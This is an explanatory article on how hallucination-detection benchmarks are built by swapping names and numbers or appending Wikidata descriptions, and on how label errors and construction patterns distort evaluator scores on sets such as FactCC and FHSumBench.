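# Hallucination benchmarks built from entity swaps and inserted descriptions, and how models can overfit to their construction

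## Why hallucination tests are built by editing correct text

In research on language models, a hallucination is generated content that is false or that the source text does not support. Researchers measure how well a system detects hallucinations by testing it on a benchmark, a set of texts labeled by whether they contain one. In many benchmarks, the builders deliberately put errors into correct texts, for example by replacing a name, date or number with another (an entity swap) or by adding a false description after a name (an appositive, as in "Belfast, a city in America"). This produces many examples with known labels with little effort, but it also leaves patterns in the text that a detector can learn to spot without checking any facts.

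### Faithful to the source, true of the world

The definition above contains two standards. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with its source, and factuality is its agreement with the world, whatever the source says. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two differ. A news article reports that detectives arrested a woman over a child's death after an incident in Belfast. A correct summary says she is in custody at a hospital in Belfast. Adding "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast" gives the summary a true detail that the article never mentions. If the added phrase is "a city in America" instead, the detail is still missing from the article and is also false of this Belfast.

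| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the article** | The woman is in custody in Belfast | The article gives the wrong month for the incident and the summary repeats it |
| **Absent from the article** | "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" (factual hallucination) | "Belfast, a city in America" (non-factual hallucination) |

The example of the wrong month is invented. Qi and colleagues exclude cases like it by assuming that their source articles are correct. That assumption is reasonable for edited news, but would be less so for a system that summarises forum posts.

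Factual hallucinations also occur in ordinary model output. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, show a summary in which a model expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct and useful but do not appear in the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found no consensus on whether such additions are mistakes, and accept them when they are true and improve the summary. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is true of the world but unfaithful to the passage,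 so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which standard the benchmark applies.

Maynez and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add information from outside it. Later work has kept this distinction. Both Belfast additions are extrinsic. Swapping one person in an article for another mentioned in it creates an intrinsic error.

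### Evaluators and their scores

An evaluator is any system that judges whether a text contains a hallucination. Some evaluators are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT, an early pre-trained language model, to classify pairs of a document and a summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent. Others are general language models prompted to judge a summary against its article, with no special training. A third kind is the probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations instead of its words.

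Balanced accuracy is one of three measures of evaluator performance that recur in this literature. It is the average of an evaluator's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and its accuracy on clean ones. Suppose a benchmark holds 100 summaries, 10 of which contain a hallucination. An evaluator that labels every summary clean is right 90% of the time but catches no hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% and 100%, or 50%, the same as random guessing. An evaluator that catches 6 of the 10 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 clean ones has a balanced accuracy of 75%, the average of 60% and 90%.

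F1 concentrates on the hallucinated class. It combines precision, the share of flags that are correct (6 of 15, or 0.40), with recall, the share of hallucinations that the evaluator catches (6 of 10, or 0.60):

F1 = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48

Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends on the proportion of hallucinated examples in the data. If the same evaluator, with the same error rates, is tested on 50 hallucinated and 50 clean summaries, its F1 rises to 0.71 while its balanced accuracy stays at 75%. An F1 from a test set split evenly between planted errors and clean text is therefore hard to compare with an F1 from a natural collection in which errors are rare.

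AUROC applies to evaluators that output a score without a fixed threshold for calling an example hallucinated. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two hallucinated summaries score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 0.75.

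### The trouble with natural errors

Natural errors are those that models make during ordinary tasks and that people later find and label. They are the obvious test material, but some kinds are scarce while others are plentiful.

Maynez and colleagues collected one of the standard sets. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine summaries and one human summary, and had three trained annotators mark the hallucinations in all 2,500 pairs. In a second round, they used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated machine summaries were true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Qi and colleagues reused this set under the name M-XSum and dropped the examples with inconsistent annotations. Non-factual hallucinations made up 92% of the remaining examples, so an evaluator that always answered "non-factual" would be right 92% of the time without recognising a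 single true addition.

Other collections are unbalanced in other ways. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 machine summaries and found that 68% were supported by the article, 16% were factual hallucinations and 15% were non-factual ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports hallucinations in 251 of 800 chatbot responses from real conversations in 2023. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts and 85 with the user's request. Only 9 conflicted with the context of the conversation, which is too few for a test. The hallucination rate varied by topic and reached 60% in mathematics.

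Researchers can raise the share of hallucinations in a collection of naturally produced answers without editing the text. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, kept only questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, reasoning that such answers are more often wrong. In the resulting benchmark, TRIVIA+, 35% of the answers contain hallucinations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter may miss subtle errors that keep most of the reference wording, although when they checked, detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05 across levels of overlap.

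Someone then has to label the examples, and Kryściński and colleagues call large-scale human labelling for this task "prohibitively expensive". They tried crowdsourcing but gave up because the annotators agreed too little. They cite an earlier result as showing that agreement, measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example.

The earlier paper reports a milder result than the citation suggests. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had two annotators from their lab label the 140 sentences of 50 summaries. They also collected 14 crowd labels for each sentence and measured how closely the pooled crowd labels matched the lab's. The crowd's agreement with these experts was already substantial with 3 workers and levelled off at 9, with a κ of 0.74. Each worker received $0.20 per summary, so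 nine workers cost $1.80. That is affordable for a test set of a few hundred summaries, but a training set of 100,000 would cost $180,000.

Annotation has remained difficult in more recent work. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds and gathered up to six labels per sample, because a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. They suspect that the long source texts led to the errors. Ren and colleagues measured agreement among three trained annotators at a κ of 0.591.

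Finished labels contain mistakes too. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) re-examined 101 news summaries that were marked as consistent in AggreFact, a human-labelled collection, but that GPT-4 marked as inconsistent. A human annotator confirmed that GPT-4 had identified a real inconsistency in 80 of them, so at least 6% of the collection's labels are wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) similarly reports that where language models and human annotators disagreed, adjudicators mostly sided with the models. It attributes part of the disagreement to people's differing ideas of what a hallucination is.

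Annotators agree more on some tasks. Cao and colleagues reached a κ of 0.809 when annotators judged one name or number at a time, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reached 0.808 on answers to factual questions. Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading a long document and searching a whole passage for an error that may not be there.

### Planting errors instead

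When test builders introduce an error into correct text, they don't have to search for it, because they already know where it is and how to label it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, say they took this approach because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to annotate. Their benchmark has about 42,000 pairs of a factual and a hallucinated sample, and its text portion records where each false span begins and ends. Builders can also control how many examples of each kind a test contains. Qi and colleagues, who add true or false descriptions after names, obtained 1,336 summaries in three nearly equal groups.

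Even when people check the edits, this costs less than having them label natural errors. In the protocol of *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, an annotator verifies one summary against its document and then, having already read the document, judges many small changes to the summary. Covering a new subject area this way cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 for labelling natural errors at similar pay. Agreement between annotators (κ) was 0.92 after borderline cases were removed. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), whose annotators see the original and edited text together, reports an average of 0.83. These figures are not evidence that planted errors have better labels in every respect, since comparing two versions of a sentence is easier than an evaluator's job.

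Planted errors can be used to test an existing evaluator or to train a new one. Qi and colleagues use them to test prompted language models as evaluators. Kryściński and colleagues trained their classifier on sentences altered by rule, such as by swapping names and numbers, then tested it on 503 sentences written by summarisation models, which they had labelled by hand. Qiu and colleagues use the same kind of data for both training and testing.

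A flaw in the construction causes different problems in testing and training. In a test, a pattern that gives away the edited text inflates the score of any evaluator that responds to it. A prompted model that has seen no examples from the dataset has had little chance to learn the pattern. A classifier or probe trained on such examples can learn it, because relying on the pattern lowers training error just as checking facts would, and is usually easier. If the test set is built by the same procedure, the pattern still works there, so readers can't tell from the score that the model relies on it.

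### From a high score to a real ability

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing to set out what such a step requires. They write it as

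M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and A stands for the additional assumptions that the conclusion needs. Under ordinary statistical conditions (the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them) a score supports a modest conclusion, namely that the model would do about as well on more data of the same kind. For planted errors, "the same kind" means more errors from the same procedure.

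People who build and use these benchmarks usually want more. They want to go from "this evaluator scores well on planted errors" to "this evaluator detects hallucinations". That inference needs three premises:

1. **The labels are right.** The summary with "a city in America" really is false, and the summary with the clean label really contains nothing that the article fails to support.
2. **The score comes from checking the text against the evidence.** The evidence is the article when the standard is faithfulness, and knowledge of the world when it is factuality. The rival explanation is a construction pattern, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the builders made the dataset. An evaluator that flagged any summary with a short description after a place name would catch both edited Belfast summaries without reading the article or knowing where Belfast is.
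3. **Planted errors resemble natural ones closely enough for the skill to carry over.** A model that summarises the Belfast article might never move the city to America. It might attach the murder charge to the wrong person, and using the wrong subject or object is among the common mistakes that Falke and colleagues found in machine summaries.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. A dataset with perfect labels may be full of patterns that give away the answers. An evaluator that checks every planted error instead of relying on such patterns may still encounter no similar errors in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such an argument to a bridge, since one failed premise, like one failed span, may be enough to bring it down.

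When a premise fails, a narrower claim may still hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse, but the better models still outperformed the others. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat ImageNet scores as good evidence of how models rank but weak evidence of their absolute error rates on other images.

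## Swapping names, dates and numbers

The first of the three premises, that the labels are right, depends on how the errors get into the text. After an entity swap, the builder labels the new sentence as wrong, often without anyone reading it. Later builders reused or adjusted the rules that Kryściński and colleagues wrote to train their classifier, FactCC.

### The FactCC procedure

The data starts as unlabelled news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A program picks a random sentence from an article and treats it as a claim about that article. The claim is consistent with the article because it was copied from it.

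The program then makes edited copies. One kind of edit is meant to keep the meaning: Google's translation service turns the claim into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back into English. The resulting paraphrase keeps the label "consistent". Four other edits change the meaning and give the label "inconsistent":

- An entity swap replaces a person, place or institution with another one that the article names.
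- A number swap does the same with dates and quantities. In one example, a $12.6 million lien on a house becomes a $3.45 million lien.
- A pronoun swap turns "his estranged wife" into "your estranged wife".
- A negation turns "Snow was predicted" into "Snow wasn't predicted", or removes a "not" that was already there.

Kryściński and colleagues chose these edits after studying the output of summarisation models, where wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common errors. Finally, the program adds noise by deleting or repeating words at random. Summarisation models also made these errors, and the classifier had to tolerate them.

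In outline:

```
for each article:
    pick one sentence at random as the claim
    save (article, claim, "consistent")
    for each meaning-preserving edit:
        save (article, edited claim, "consistent")

for each example saved so far:
    for each meaning-changing edit:
        save (article, edited claim, "inconsistent")

for each saved example:
    for each word in the claim:
        with a preset probability, delete or repeat the word
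```

The result was 1,003,355 training examples, 50.2% of them inconsistent. The outline must be incomplete, since four meaning-changing edits would produce up to four inconsistent claims for every consistent one. Kryściński and colleagues presumably discarded many of the inconsistent claims or applied only some of the edits to each claim.

The program also records where in the article each claim came from and which words in the claim were changed. Kryściński and colleagues used these records to train a second version of the classifier, which highlights the passage relevant to a claim and the words in the claim that may be wrong.

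### Choosing the replacement

An example from FactCC shows that a poorly chosen replacement can make a swap easy to spot. The original sentence begins "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday", and the swapped version begins "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday". Because Bordeaux is a French city and a football club, not a person, both a reader and a classifier that has learned to detect odd replacements can reject the sentence without checking the article.

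The oddity arises because the program puts people, places and institutions in one group and lets any name in it replace any other. The code that Kryściński and colleagues released is slightly stricter with figures, swapping dates only for dates and numbers only for numbers, but it still groups all names together. Matching the type of name removes the worst mistakes but not all of them. If only a person could replace a person, the program could still produce "Charlton coach Alou Diarra had said on Monday", which reads well but has Diarra announcing in the third person that he is training with the team.

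Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, measured how much the type matters. They edited the passage that a question-answering model reads, so that "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan". A model that still answers "Germany" is relying on memory instead of the passage. They graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind of swap for whether the new name fitted the sentence grammatically. Unedited passages passed 98% of the time, and passages with a same-type replacement passed 84% of the time. Only 16% passed with a different-type replacement, such as "the United Nations" in place of Saint Peter at the gates of heaven. FactCC should do better than 16%, because swaps within its broad group sometimes replace one person with another by chance and never replace a name with a date.

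Builders also choose where replacements come from. FactCC takes them from the article, which produces intrinsic errors, which misrepresent what the article contains. *CLIFF* (2021), a method for training more faithful summarisation models, does the same but requires each replacement to have the same type as the original. It makes one edited copy of a summary for each name in it. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead draws on a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers from Wikipedia and rejects any replacement that already appears in the passage. Applied to summaries, such a rule would produce extrinsic errors, and an evaluator could catch many of them by checking whether the name appears in the article.

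Even two entities of the same type can be very different. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which swaps the reference answers that language models use for grading, replaces the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Elizabeth II in one setting and with the little-known Izumi Iimura in another. All three are people, but only Buffon is a plausible answer to a question about football. Similarity is easier to control for numbers. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) imitates mistakes that the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei has corrected in print. It keeps a new year within five years of the old one and gives most other new numbers as many digits as the originals. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), which plants errors in English translations of Sinhala sentences, usually moves a number v up or down by a random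 amount between 1 and the larger of 10 and 0.2v, so 40 can shift by up to 10 and 1,000 by up to 200.

In a longer text, the builder must also decide whether to replace one mention or all of them. Replacing a single mention makes the text contradict itself, so an evaluator could find the error without the source. Replacing every mention avoids this but can alter more than intended. Ju and colleagues' program changed "Chicago" to "Amritsar" throughout a passage about the actor David Soul. His birthplace became "Amritsar, Illinois", and a baseball team became the "Amritsar White Sox".

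| Generator | Source of the replacement | Required match | Mentions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | The same article | Same broad group | One |
| *CLIFF* | The same article | Same type | One name per edited copy |
| Longpre and colleagues (main version) | Other answers in the dataset | Same type, out of five | All |
| Ju and colleagues | Bank of 76,953 entities | Same type, out of eight, and roughly similar length | All |
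| Iwamoto and colleagues (names) | Suggestions from a language model | Same type, out of five | All |
| Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (names) | Pool from 2,000 reference sentences | Same type | One |

### Chains of edits

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke combine swaps with other edits. They start from 7,500 Sinhala sentences with correct English translations and plan five corrupted versions of each translation. Besides swapping names and numbers, their program can replace a word with its antonym or exchange the subject and object of a verb, so that "The manager contacted the client" becomes "The client contacted the manager". It does not exchange pronouns, because an ungrammatical result such as "him contacted she" would reveal the edit. The fifth edit uses a translation model to rewrite the English sentence with settings that favour unlikely words. The program keeps the rewrite only if it differs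 enough from the original on an automatic measure of similarity.

The program can apply two of these edits in sequence. The first is a rewrite with a probability of 80% and a rule-based edit otherwise. The program then adds a second edit of a different kind with a probability of 80%. The similarity check rejected almost two thirds of the rewrites, and the program used a rule-based edit instead where one could apply. Few sentences had a suitable subject and object, so exchanging them was the first edit in only 895 of the 32,577 corrupted translations, or 3%.

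Another 4,923 of the planned errors, 13% of the total, were not introduced. In most of these cases the program had rejected the rewrite and found nothing in the sentence that its rules could change, so it restored the correct translation and labelled it faithful. It did the same for a further 109 versions because a grammar checker found more than two mistakes in them. These failures did little harm because the program could detect them and the detection experiments excluded the restored sentences.

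The rewrites caused a less visible problem. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke label individual words, so their program has to decide which words of a rewritten sentence are hallucinated. It marks the words that differ from the original but spares those with similar spelling. For two words a and b, with M matching letters, the similarity is

sim(a, b) = 2M / (|a| + |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the words. "Colour" and "color" share five letters, which gives 10/11, or 0.91. That is above the threshold of 0.80, so the program treats the change as harmless. "Stated" and "said" score only 6/10, and the program marks "stated" as a hallucination although the meaning is the same. The threshold also lets real changes through: in a sample of 20 spared words that scored between 0.80 and 0.90, nine were different words. A purely rule-based swap avoids this difficulty, because the program knows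 exactly which word it changed.

### Errors written by a language model

Swaps can only produce errors that fit a rule. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had language models write the errors instead, partly because they thought powerful models could easily recognise entity swaps. They used the data to train FAVA, a model that marks and corrects errors in other models' answers.

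Most of FAVA's training examples start from a Wikipedia passage, which ChatGPT rewrites in another genre, such as a blog post or a speech. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserts errors of six types. Three types contradict the evidence: a wrong entity, a wrong relation (Lionel Messi "relocated from Spain" instead of "to Spain") and a sentence that is false as a whole. The other three are invented things, subjective statements and unverifiable statements, such as a claim that Messi sees his physical therapist every Wednesday. The model wraps each error in a tag that gives its type. A program then removes the tags to make FAVA's input and keeps the tagged version as the target output.

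The models insert one type at a time because in pilot tests ChatGPT confused the types when it had to insert several at once. The full set has 35,074 examples, split roughly equally among the six types. It cost about $3,000, or 9 cents per example.

Mishra and colleagues checked by hand whether the errors inserted in 50 examples followed the definitions of their types and were realistic. On each criterion, an example scored 2 if all its inserted errors met it, 1 if at least half did and 0 otherwise. The average was 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for being realistic. Inserting all the errors with one prompt gave only 1.1 and 0.9, so the slower method clearly helps. Even so, an average of 1.66 means that between 17% and 34% of the examples contained at least one insertion that broke the definitions. Many of these insertions may still be false statements of the wrong type, which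 matters less for a test of whether a text contains any hallucination.

### Edits that create no error

Swapping an entity always changes the words but doesn't always create an error. The simplest failure occurs when the replacement is an alias for the original entity. Longpre and colleagues replace "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter" on purpose, to test whether harmless name changes affect a model. A program that draws replacements from the same article can do this by accident. If an article uses both "Mr Juncker" and "Jean-Claude Juncker", a program that compares only the words will treat them as different entities. Kryściński and colleagues required the two swapped entities to be distinct but don't describe a check for aliases.

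Iwamoto and colleagues measured how often a swap fails to introduce an error. The language model that generated their replacements sometimes produced a synonym, such as one Japanese word for Europe in place of another. They used a second language model to filter out such cases among the swapped names and antonyms, which removed about 20% of the generated data. They then read the 1,100 edited articles in their test set and found 30 that still contained no error. In one, a company operating in "the Americas" now operated in "North America", which was also true. An evaluator that judged every article correctly would therefore seem to miss 2.7% of the errors. Another 75 edits introduced errors that were too easy to spot, such as a financial half-year that ran "from April to April".

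An error rate of 2.7% is low enough for most comparisons between evaluators. The 20% is more worrying because many builders use no such filter. But it probably overstates the problem for FactCC, which draws replacement names at random from the article. A random draw will pick a synonym less often than a language model filling a gap in a sentence, which tends to suggest words that fit.

A replacement can also be true without being a synonym. In *CLIFF*'s example, a summary about a rare owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" is changed to say Bettisfield, a name taken from the article. Bettisfield is a Welsh village that historically belonged to Flintshire. The owl may well have been found there, in which case the edit made the summary more precise. Swapping subject and object can also leave a sentence true, as in "Anna married Ben" (an invented example). Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's grammar filter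 would not catch this.

Swapping an entity doesn't always make a sentence false. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) uses questions with more than one valid answer and deliberately replaces one valid answer with another. In a summary, a swap like this can produce a factual hallucination, which is a true statement that the source doesn't support. A benchmark that labels every swapped sentence "false" mislabels such statements, but the label "unsupported by the source" would be accurate.

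Automatic quality checks miss most of these problems. Ju and colleagues audited 200 of their 99,094 examples and report that all of them passed. The audit checked whether the new name was present, the old one was gone, the passage had changed and its length was still reasonable. "Amritsar, Illinois" passes all four tests, and so would an alias. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't measure whether the text sounds natural. The audit also covered only the half of the data that came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia. One printed example from the other half gives "Sri Lanka" as the new answer, but its passage still names the Maldives. This may only be a slip in the printed table.

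Human checks catch more faulty edits. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) used GPT-4 to insert errors into sentences from biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. Two native speakers of each language then compared every edited sentence with its original, and the builders dropped edits that introduced no error or broke the grammar. If GPT-4 supplied the five sentences per biography it was instructed to, the finished dataset lacks 19% of the English pairs, 23% of the Arabic ones and 25% of the Turkish ones. Some of the missing pairs were dropped for bad grammar, so the share of edits that introduced no error must be lower.

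### Originals that were already wrong

The label on the unedited text can also be wrong. Abdaljalil and colleagues told their annotators to treat the original sentence as true, but the instructions they gave GPT-4 show how an original can be false. One sample "original" says that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in Chemistry, when one of her two was in Physics. Another says that Neil Armstrong landed on Mars in 1969, and its "hallucinated" version says that he landed on the Moon in 2000. These sentences only illustrate the task and are not part of the dataset, but an annotator who followed the same rule with a false biography would mark the false sentence as correct.

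FactCC largely avoids this problem when the standard is faithfulness, because a sentence copied exactly from an article agrees with the article even if the article is mistaken. The labels on its edited positives are less reliable. In the paraphrase that Kryściński and colleagues print as an example, back-translation changes "bribery charges" to "bribery allegations", but a charge is more than an allegation. The noise step carries a similar risk, since randomly deleting a "not" reverses a claim without changing its label.

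Swapping details in a reference summary is riskier than swapping them in a sentence from the article, because the summary may already contain errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, point out that swap-based methods assume both that the edited summary is wrong and that the reference summary is right. The second assumption holds fairly well for the CNN and Daily Mail collection, where people wrote the summaries. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles, the "summary" is the article's first sentence, which often contains details that the rest of the article lacks. Goyal and Durrett cite Maynez and colleagues' finding that 75% of XSum's reference summaries are noisy or non-factual.

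When a builder applies swaps to such references, most of the edited summaries are still labelled correctly, although the swapped name may not be their only error. But up to three quarters of the unedited summaries are wrongly labelled clean. A classifier trained on these pairs would learn to accept unsupported details in summaries without a swapped name.

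## Adding true and false descriptions after names

Benchmark builders can deliberately create a factual hallucination (a claim that is true but absent from the source) by adding a description after a name. Swapping names creates one only by accident. Qi and colleagues built FHSumBench (the Factual Hallucination in Summarization Benchmark) by adding descriptions. An evaluator must classify each summary as containing a factual hallucination, a non-factual hallucination or no hallucination.

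### From one correct summary to three classes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect correct summaries. Some come from FactCollect, a dataset in which summaries already carry the label "correct". Others come from XEnt, the dataset that Cao and colleagues labelled name by name, after a program deletes the words that annotators marked as non-factual.
2. Find the names in each summary with a standard name-recognition program.
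3. Look up each name in Wikidata, a free database of people, places and things, and copy its description. Only 35.9% of the names had a match.
4. Append a description to the name. The name's own description makes a factual hallucination, and an unrelated one picked at random makes a non-factual hallucination.

Wikidata's descriptions are suitable for adding after names because they are short enough to follow a comma. *Adding description*, in the WDQS tutorial on searching Wikidata, defines a description as a short phrase that helps distinguish items with the same or similar names.

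In the Belfast example, the correct label for the unedited summary is "no hallucination". The program recognises "Belfast" as a name and adds "a city of the United Kingdom". An evaluator then has to notice that the article doesn't give this detail and use its own knowledge or a database to determine that it is true. If the program adds "a city in America" instead, the evaluator follows the same two steps but finds that the detail is false. An evaluator that checks only whether the summary is true will label the version with "a city of the United Kingdom" as "no hallucination". One that checks only the article will flag both edits but can't tell which description is true.

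The finished benchmark has 501 factual hallucinations, 410 non-factual ones and 425 clean summaries. No expert had to write or label the edits. Qi and colleagues argue that the method gives them more control than asking a language model to invent errors.

The two hallucinated classes have the same form, so an evaluator can't separate them just by detecting a description. But the clean summaries have no added description, so a rule that looks only for a description after a name could pick out many of the edited summaries. The edits also cover only one form of true addition. In the Juncker summary from Cao and colleagues, the added title comes before the name. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a model correctly added the year 2016 to a London mayoral election that the article left undated.

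The low match rate in step 3 probably skews the benchmark towards well-known names. Language models have learned the most about these names, which should make false descriptions easier to recognise. It could also make true additions harder to catch, since a model that has already learned a fact may not detect that the article lacks it.

### How language models scored

Qi and colleagues report detailed results for three models released in 2024: Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o. They tried each as a plain judge, which sees the article and the summary and relies on its own knowledge for anything else. They also tried two changes to the prompt, adding three labelled examples or the instruction "Think step by step", and three ways of supplying outside knowledge:

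- Knowledge retrieval breaks the summary into claims, looks up the names in each claim and adds what it finds to the prompt.
- Concurrent retrieval writes a search query for each claim and searches the article and the knowledge base at the same time.
- Reflection retrieval searches the article first. The model then considers what is still missing and writes a second query for the knowledge base.

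The table shows F1 scores on FHSumBench. F1 here combines the average precision and average recall across the three classes. Random guessing scores 0.32.

| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| With three labelled examples | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Knowledge retrieval | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
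| Concurrent retrieval | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Reflection retrieval | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The changes to the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o. Reflection retrieval raised its score by 0.04 and Llama3-8B's by almost 0.14, which brought the small model level with GPT-4o as a plain judge. The gain depended on the source of the outside knowledge. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a different knowledge base, its average recall fell from 0.46 to 0.36. A retrieval method has an advantage if its knowledge base contains the same short descriptions that the benchmark's builders inserted.

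Older evaluators did worse. Qi and colleagues paired tools that check faithfulness with tools that check factuality, and the best pair scored 0.39. EntFA, the classifier that Cao and colleagues trained to separate factual from non-factual hallucinations, scored 0.32, the same as guessing. EntFA classifies one name, date or number at a time, mainly by comparing how probable it is with and without the article. This works poorly on FHSumBench because the original name is usually correct and the problem is in the phrase after it. If that phrase contains no name or number, EntFA has no new item to classify.

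The F1 scores probably make the language models look closer to guessing than they were. As a plain judge, GPT-4o correctly labelled 41% of the factual hallucinations, 95% of the non-factual ones and 51% of the clean summaries. These shares are the recall for each class, so average recall should be

(0.41 + 0.95 + 0.51) / 3 = 0.62

but the published figure is 0.465. Dividing by four instead of three gives 0.468, which matches to within rounding. A likely explanation is that the judges rule on faithfulness and factuality separately, which allows four combinations of answers. One of them, "faithful but false", applies to no summary in the benchmark. If GPT-4o sometimes gave that answer, the scoring program may have counted it as a fourth class with a score of zero. Averaged over the three real classes, GPT-4o's F1 would be about 0.61 instead of 0.46.

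The scores by class are more informative than the F1. GPT-4o recognised nearly all the false descriptions but fewer than half of the true ones. To see why, Qi and colleagues inspected 30 errors from its step-by-step run. In 19 of them (63.3%), GPT-4o had labelled a hallucinated summary "no hallucination", either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the added text as part of the article. The sample is small, so the share among all its errors in that run could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 78%. But the explanation fits the class scores, because a model that checks claims against its memory will catch a British city described as "a city in America" and miss one described as "a city of the United Kingdom".

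Qi and colleagues give less attention to GPT-4o's other weakness, which is that it found a hallucination, or at least some fault, in about half of the clean summaries. Some of these may be false alarms, but others may be real errors in summaries that were mislabeled as clean.

Qi and colleagues published these results in July 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for newer models on the benchmark since. The scores are for models from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. There is some evidence that models newer than GPT-4o still use their own knowledge over the text they are given, although it comes from a writing task rather than a judging task. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn supplied facts into text and told them to use nothing else. When Llama4-Scout was given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of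 White Mountain, it wrote the correct date, 1620. Small and medium-sized models hallucinated about twice as often when the supplied facts were false as when they were true, but large models did about equally well on both. A strong current model might therefore do much better on FHSumBench's true descriptions than GPT-4o did.

Qi and colleagues also tested the three models on M-XSum, whose errors are natural. With reflection retrieval, GPT-4o came first on FHSumBench but last on M-XSum, where it scored 0.45 and the other two each scored 0.48. This is only weak evidence that different models are better at judging planted and natural errors. M-XSum consists almost entirely of non-factual hallucinations, so the other two classes in the average have very few examples, and a few different answers could change the order.

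### Descriptions that get the wrong label

The labels in FHSumBench depend on each inserted description being absent from the article and on the program correctly identifying it as true or false, and either assumption can be wrong.

**The article may imply the description.** Maynez and colleagues don't count information as a hallucination if a reader can infer it from the document, and Cao and colleagues use a similar definition. A program that appends a description doesn't check whether the article implies it. In one example from Qi and colleagues, the program added a description to "Scotland" that the article arguably implies, yet the label is "factual hallucination".

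Inserted descriptions probably repeat information from the article more often for people than for places, because news articles usually explain who someone is. Maynez and colleagues reprint an article that identifies Zac Goldsmith as an MP and covers his campaign to become mayor of London. If a program added "British politician" after his name, the new phrase would restate information already in the article. An evaluator that answered "no hallucination" would be correct under Maynez and colleagues' definition, but the benchmark would mark it wrong.

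Belfast is a harder case. If the article mentioned the Police Service of Northern Ireland, readers could infer the added phrase only if they knew that Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom. Whether the phrase counts as a hallucination then depends on how much background knowledge an inference may use, and annotators could reasonably disagree about that.

A random description may happen to be true, because many Wikidata descriptions resemble one another. Xu and Cao (2025), in *Analysis and Generation of Wikidata Descriptions*, found that a few attributes account for most descriptions of cities, universities and mathematicians. Suppose that 10% of the descriptions in a pool read "English footballer". One random draw in ten would then give an English footballer a true description, but the label would still be "non-factual hallucination". Excluding every description that happens to fit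 is harder than excluding identical ones, since a person whose own entry says "member of parliament" may also be a "British lawyer".

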